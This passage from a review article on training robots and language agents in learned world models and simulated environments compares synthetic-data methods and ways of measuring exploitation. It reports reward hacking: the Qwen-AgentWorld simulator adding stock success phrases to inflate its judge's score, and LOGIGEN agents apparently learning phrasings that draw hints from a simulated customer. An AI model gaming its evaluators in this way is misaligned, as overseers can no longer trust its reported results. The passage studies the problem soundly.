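The policy improved on the cube task even in the round in which it exploited the model's errors, so a rising real score doesn't rule out exploitation.

Both rounds of practice started from the same imitating policy, so the second policy was better because its world model was better, not because it had practised longer. However, the second gain was only four trials out of 30 on each task, so its size is very uncertain.

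As with the failed jumps, the policy's real failures supplied the data that the model lacked. The remaining difficulty is that each round of practice for one task took 25 to 35 hours of computing, and each refit needs new trials on the robot.

### WorldSample's limit on the synthetic share

Most of these methods update the policy only on imagined attempts. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead mixes synthetic data into ordinary training on a real robot. It caps the synthetic ratio at 0.30 because its critic learns by bootstrapping, which can spread errors from the synthetic data.

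To make the synthetic data, the program takes a sequence of actions that the robot performed and changes it slightly, for example by making some movements up to 20% larger or smaller. The video model predicts what would have happened, and a reward model labels the result a success or a failure. Because the new actions stay close to recorded ones, the video model is less likely to make large errors.

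Two further rules protect the critic. The program balances imagined successes against imagined failures, so the synthetic data doesn't push the critic's values up or down overall. It also uses less synthetic data while the policy's actions are still very random, and more as they become consistent.

WorldSample's synthetic share therefore rises during training, whereas Lai and colleagues found that MBPO did better when the share fell. The two results may be compatible, because WorldSample's video model starts with only 20 demonstrations and improves greatly once it trains on the robot's own attempts. If the model improves faster than the value estimates from real data, a rising synthetic share makes sense.

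On five real tasks, WorldSample reached an average success rate of 82%, compared with 56% for the same kind of agent trained without synthetic data. It also needed 23,000 training steps on average instead of 56,000. The researchers tested its two rules on a task in which the robot inserts a block into a hole.

| Version | Success | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 63% | 40,000 |
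| Synthetic data with neither rule | 86% | 32,000 |
| Balancing only | 61% | 18,000 |
| Scheduling only | 76% | 12,000 |
| Both rules | 95% | 10,000 |

Using neither rule gave a better final policy than using only one. But the version with neither rule also trained for much longer, so the comparison doesn't show that one rule is worse than none. It does show that unregulated synthetic data could still produce a good policy on this task, though slowly. Xue and colleagues argue that the rules prevent the critic from overestimating values, and their plots of the critic's estimates support this. They didn't vary the cap, so there is no evidence that 0.30 is the best limit.

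### Imitating the best imagined attempts

VLAW uses far more synthetic data than WorldSample and sets no cap or schedule for it. In each of two rounds, the robot makes 50 real attempts at each kind of task. Guo and colleagues refit the video model on these attempts and use it to generate 500 imagined ones. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about a video, picks out the successes. The policy then learns to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

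Success rose by 39.2 percentage points across five kinds of task, including scooping nuts and wiping a whiteboard. A version that imitated only the real successes gained 11.6 points less, which suggests that the synthetic data accounted for that part of the improvement. On the hardest task, drawing a circle, halving the number of synthetic attempts made the policy worse, so the larger amount of synthetic data was still helping. Removing the real attempts also made it worse.

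A toy example, not taken from these papers, shows why imitation can work even with so much synthetic data. Suppose a policy uses a legitimate method in 99% of attempts, and this method succeeds 20% of the time. In the other 1%, it uses a trick that always succeeds in the video model but never in reality. The trick then makes up 4.8% of the imagined successes, so a policy that imitates them perfectly will use it 4.8% of the time, which does little harm.

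But if the policy repeats this in the same model, and the honest method gets no better, the odds of using the trick grow fivefold each round. The policy will use the trick 20% of the time after two rounds, 56% after three and 86% after four. Imitation therefore limits how far the policy can shift toward exploiting the model in one round, but doesn't remove the incentive to do so. VLAW also refits its model before the second round, when real attempts can expose the trick.

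GRPO updates the policy in many smaller steps. WoVR+ made 50 updates in a fixed world model on its six real tasks, and each update used 512 new attempts by the latest policy. If exploiting an error in the model earns reward, the policy will do it more often in the next batch and receive more reward for it. The same amount of synthetic data can therefore be riskier for a policy that optimises against the model than for one that imitates selected attempts from it.

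*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter selection method. It generates several imagined attempts from the same starting point and trains the policy to imitate only the one with the highest estimated advantage, provided this is above a threshold. The paper reports a 38% improvement in real success over π0.5, a widely used VLA model. Choosing the best of several estimates brings back the optimizer's curse. The threshold excludes attempts with a low estimated advantage, even if they are the best of the group, but it doesn't exclude bad attempts whose estimated advantage is wrongly high.

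Imitating successful attempts gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the world model's errors than reinforcement learning does, but it can also improve the policy less. Zhou and colleagues tested imitation on 401 real successes and 480 imagined in WoVR+'s world model. From random starting positions, the success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.6%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO in the world model raised it to 93.8%, apparently on the same bell-clicking task, since the initial success rates are identical. From a fixed set of starting positions, the two methods were almost equal, at 91% and 92%. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, which imitation discards, and it can keep generating new attempts as the policy improves.

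Xue and colleagues got more mixed results on real robots. They adapted VLAW and WMPO to their own robot and gave both the same world model. WMPO, which optimises inside the model, inserted a block in 82% of trials, compared with 47% for VLAW, which uses imitation. VLAW did better at moving a ring from one pillar to another, the hardest of the five tasks, succeeding in 32% of trials against WMPO's 23%. Optimising in the model may have been riskier on that task because the model's predictions were worse, but the researchers didn't measure its accuracy on each task.

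## Language agents trained in simulated environments

A language agent is a language model that acts on a computer by running commands, opening web pages or calling tools, such as a program that looks up an order. Practising on live systems is slow and risky. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent learning on the real web might accidentally buy things or change accounts. Several groups therefore let the agent practise with a second language model that simulates the website, shell or database.

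### How a language model simulates an environment

The simulator receives a description of the environment, a record of the session so far and the agent's latest action, and predicts the text that the real system would return. Suppose the agent fetches data from a local web server and passes it to a formatting program. The simulator may have to infer that the server never started because its software was never installed, and that the formatting program will therefore receive no data and print a particular error. The agent reads the error and chooses its next action. When the session ends, a language model, sometimes the simulator itself, often judges whether the agent completed the task, and this judgement becomes the reward.

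A robot's world model has to learn everything from recorded transitions, but a language model's training text already includes a great deal about shells and online shops. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini as a simulator with no extra training, giving it descriptions of the tools and one sample session.

### Invented facts, lost state and leniency

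A physics model typically gets a position or speed slightly wrong, while a language model simulating an environment is more likely to write something plausible but false. If an agent looks up a customer whose record the simulator doesn't have, the simulator will make up an email address and a date of birth. This does no harm if the simulator uses those details consistently, but invented search results could teach the agent false facts about the world.

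Simulators also often fail to predict how an action changes the environment. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models an environment's complete stored data, a tool call and the tool's code. The models had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data, and the researchers checked the predictions by running the code. When the call changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they were right in only 10% to 23% of cases. With five or more changes, six of the models were right in only 3% to 12% of cases.

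The test is strict because a single wrong field counts as a failure and some fields, such as timestamps, depend on when the code runs. The models also had to answer without first reasoning step by step. But the errors were often hard to notice, because four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of failures involving three or more changes. For example, an agent could read "transfer complete" while the simulated account kept its old balance.

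In most training, the simulator has to infer the current state from the session so far, so its errors can build up. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports that one simulator passed 96.8% of state checks in the first five turns and 91.7% after turn 25. For another type of simulator, the rate fell from 96.1% to 89.4% over the same turns.

A simulator's leniency matters most for exploitation because it can produce false successes, like the imagined grasps in robot video models. *ARGUS* (2026) examined conversations in which an agent successfully served a simulated customer. With ordinary simulators, the customer broke the rules of its role in 48% to 61% of these successes, for example by revealing key information too early or giving in when the agent struggled.

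Simulators can also be too harsh. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a persuasion task in which the model playing the listener refused to take part. The program then gave the agent a reward of zero, whatever it had said. If every attempt in a group gets zero for this reason, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

### Training a simulator: Qwen-AgentWorld

In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team released two language models built to simulate seven kinds of environment, including search engines, shells and phone apps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes three stages of training.

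1. The model learns to predict what real environments returned in recorded sessions. It also studies specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine, which help it simulate systems in those fields.
2. It trains on 7,094 selected examples that reason about the effect of an action before predicting the response.
3. It practises with reinforcement learning. A judge model scores each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and for some examples a program checks whether the answer is right. The two kinds of score have a weight of 9 to 1.

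In the third stage, the simulator learned to hack its reward by adding phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's score without improving the prediction. This could also have made the simulator more lenient, since an agent might read such a phrase after an action that should have failed. The Qwen Team countered the reward hacking with the program's checks and stricter rules for the judge.

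On the team's own benchmark, which compares predictions with real responses, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. No model scored above 38 on search, the hardest environment to simulate.

### Controlled simulation

In controlled simulation, the Qwen Team can also prompt the simulator to create particular difficulties, such as returning an occasional error, splitting a result over several pages or leaving out part of an answer. One reason to do this, given in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is that agents trained with idealised tools act as if every call will succeed at once.

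The Qwen Team tested the method on agents that use tools across many applications. The table shows the agents' success rates on two benchmarks with real software.

| Agent's training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated practice | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

MCPMark has 127 tasks, so the gain without control instructions amounts to about four tasks, while the gain with them is about 16.

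The Qwen Team attribute the weak result without control instructions to a lack of grounding, and conclude that simulated training needs an initial state with enough detail. For example, if the prompt doesn't list the files in a folder, the simulator has to invent them and may invent different ones later. This explanation is plausible and fits EnvSimBench's results. But with control instructions, the simulator also added errors and withheld results, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better grounding and how much from harder practice.

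The quality of the simulator mattered too. In a separate experiment, the team trained agents in 4,000 simulated office and coding environments. With the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model as the simulator, scores on two real benchmarks rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, the first score rose to 66.7 and the second barely changed, at 47.8.

### Beating a live search engine

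For search, the Qwen Team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029. An agent can't answer questions about these worlds from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to mistake the invented facts for real ones. The team instructed the simulator to write search results that hint at an answer without giving it in full.

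The team then compared an agent trained this way with one trained on a live search engine. Both started from the same model and took the WideSearch test, in which an agent fills in tables with information from the real web. The F1 score combines the accuracy of the entries with the share of required entries the agent found. The starting model scored 34.0%. Within the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in simulation reached 50.3% and the one trained on live search reached 45.6%.

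The agent trained in simulation learned to open more full pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0. The agent trained on live search went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information.

The simulator's error was therefore useful. It made search results less informative than they really are, so the agent learned to read whole pages, which suited a test that rewards complete tables. The same habit would waste time on simple questions. The model simulates search less accurately than any other environment, but this didn't matter much because a fictional world doesn't have to be true, only consistent.

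This result doesn't show that simulated search is generally better than real search. The live agent must have trained on different questions, since the real web has no answers to questions about invented facts. The comparison also covers only 60 steps, so the live agent might have caught up later.

Li, Inan and colleagues found a similar advantage on office tasks. After practice with o4-mini as the simulator and judge, an agent completed 64.7% of tasks involving two applications and 34.5% of those involving three. An agent that practiced in the real software completed 60.8% and 28.6%. They suggest the simulator gave more helpful feedback. For example, the real software returned a fixed error message where the simulator returned an explanation that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break.

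### Simulated practice followed by real experience

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested simulated and real practice together in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. Their system, DreamGym, predicts each step using a language model fine-tuned on recorded sessions. The model first looks up similar past experiences and reasons about what the action would do. DreamGym also creates new tasks based on those where the agent succeeds about half the time.

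The table shows success rates for agents trained with GRPO, averaged over three language models. WebShop is a simulated online shop, ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text, and WebArena is a set of realistic websites.

| Training | Real transitions | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
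| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

The figure of zero covers only real transitions collected while the agent trained; the simulator had already learned from real recordings. On WebShop, simulated practice alone worked about as well as real practice, but on ALFWorld it was clearly worse. A small amount of real practice afterwards raised both scores above those of agents with 16 times as much real experience. This resembles the DreamerV3 experiment in which a passive agent recovered after collecting some data of its own.

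The extra real practice may have corrected habits that only worked in the simulator, or it may have taught the agents more. The comparison doesn't include agents trained on 5,000 real transitions alone, so it doesn't show how much the simulated practice contributed. On WebArena, real practice worked badly because the websites are slow and hard to reset. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% there, but its table shows 9% to 15% for agents trained only in DreamGym.

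Ding and colleagues mixed imagined web sessions with real expert ones and found that imagined sessions of four or five steps worked best, because invented content built up in longer sessions. MBPO's short rollouts helped for much the same reason.

### Synthetic and real trajectories

A safer use of a simulator is to generate successful sessions for an agent to imitate. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 1,000 successful sessions from either a real environment or a simulator. Agents trained on synthetic sessions did as well as those trained on real ones on a set of science tasks, and similarly well on WebShop. Training on 1,000 of each gave better results on the science tasks than either set alone, but it also doubled the amount of data.

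Li, Inan and colleagues also varied the amount of synthetic data. With equal numbers of sessions, synthetic data roughly matched real data on two groups of benchmarks and did better on a third. Larger synthetic datasets improved the agents further. These results show that a high synthetic share can be harmless when an agent imitates selected sessions, but they provide little evidence about an agent that keeps optimising against the simulator.

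### Where exploitation is presumed and where it is measured

The Qwen Team acknowledge that an agent might benefit from quirks of the simulator or from answers leaked by the simulator's instructions, but they argue that tests in real environments eliminate this concern. Those tests show that the agents learned something useful. But an agent can improve in reality while exploiting its simulator, as the robot that pushed a cube into a dustpan did. The main results for Qwen-AgentWorld, DreamGym and the o4-mini simulator include the agents' scores in real environments but not their success rates inside the simulator, so we can't tell from these results whether the agents exploited it.

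Li, Wang and colleagues compared simulated and real success for agents that had not trained in the simulator. They recorded each agent's actions in the simulator and replayed them in the real environment. In a text adventure game, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 100% of simulated games, but the same actions succeeded in only 69% of real ones. Across seven agents, the average success rate was 99.9% in simulation and 91.6% in the real game. The simulator produced these false successes even though the agents had not been optimised to find them, so an agent trained in it would have had errors to exploit.

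The gap was usually larger for weaker agents, whose behaviour differed more from the simulator's training data. On the science tasks, training the simulator on sessions from four agents instead of one narrowed the gap. The success rate of GPT-4o-mini's simulated actions when replayed rose from 49% to 81% of the agent's usual success rate in the real environment. On WebShop, starting from real search results raised the equivalent figure for GPT-4o from 56% to nearly 100%.

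Other warnings are still mostly untested. *ARGUS* measured leniency and suggests that agents could learn to exploit it, but its figures come from finished conversations, not from agents trained on them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes "hallucination drift", which occurs when an exploring agent reaches situations the simulator wasn't trained on and the simulator's responses stop matching any real environment. One remedy is to store the state in an ordinary database, so the simulator can't forget or invent it.

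*LOGIGEN* (2026) used such a database and still found the clearest measured case of exploitation. Its agents handle customer-service requests, and a program rewards them by comparing the final database with the correct one. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer, the only simulated part of the environment. The researchers trained agents with two versions of this customer, one at temperature 0.1, which makes its replies very predictable, and one at 1.0.

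Training reward rose faster and reached a higher level with the predictable customer than with the more varied one. But on τ²-Bench, a separate customer-service test, the score of the agent trained with the predictable customer rose and then fell. The agent trained with the more varied customer held up better. Kurutach and colleagues also found that reward rose while performance elsewhere fell when ME-TRPO used a single network.

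The researchers suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from the customer. The scores alone can't confirm this, because the agent might instead have become too used to one style of conversation. The customers in τ²-Bench are also simulated, so the test doesn't show how the agent would have done with people. Raising the temperature had fewer drawbacks as a defence here than in the Doom experiment, because it varied only what the customer wrote and left the database exact.
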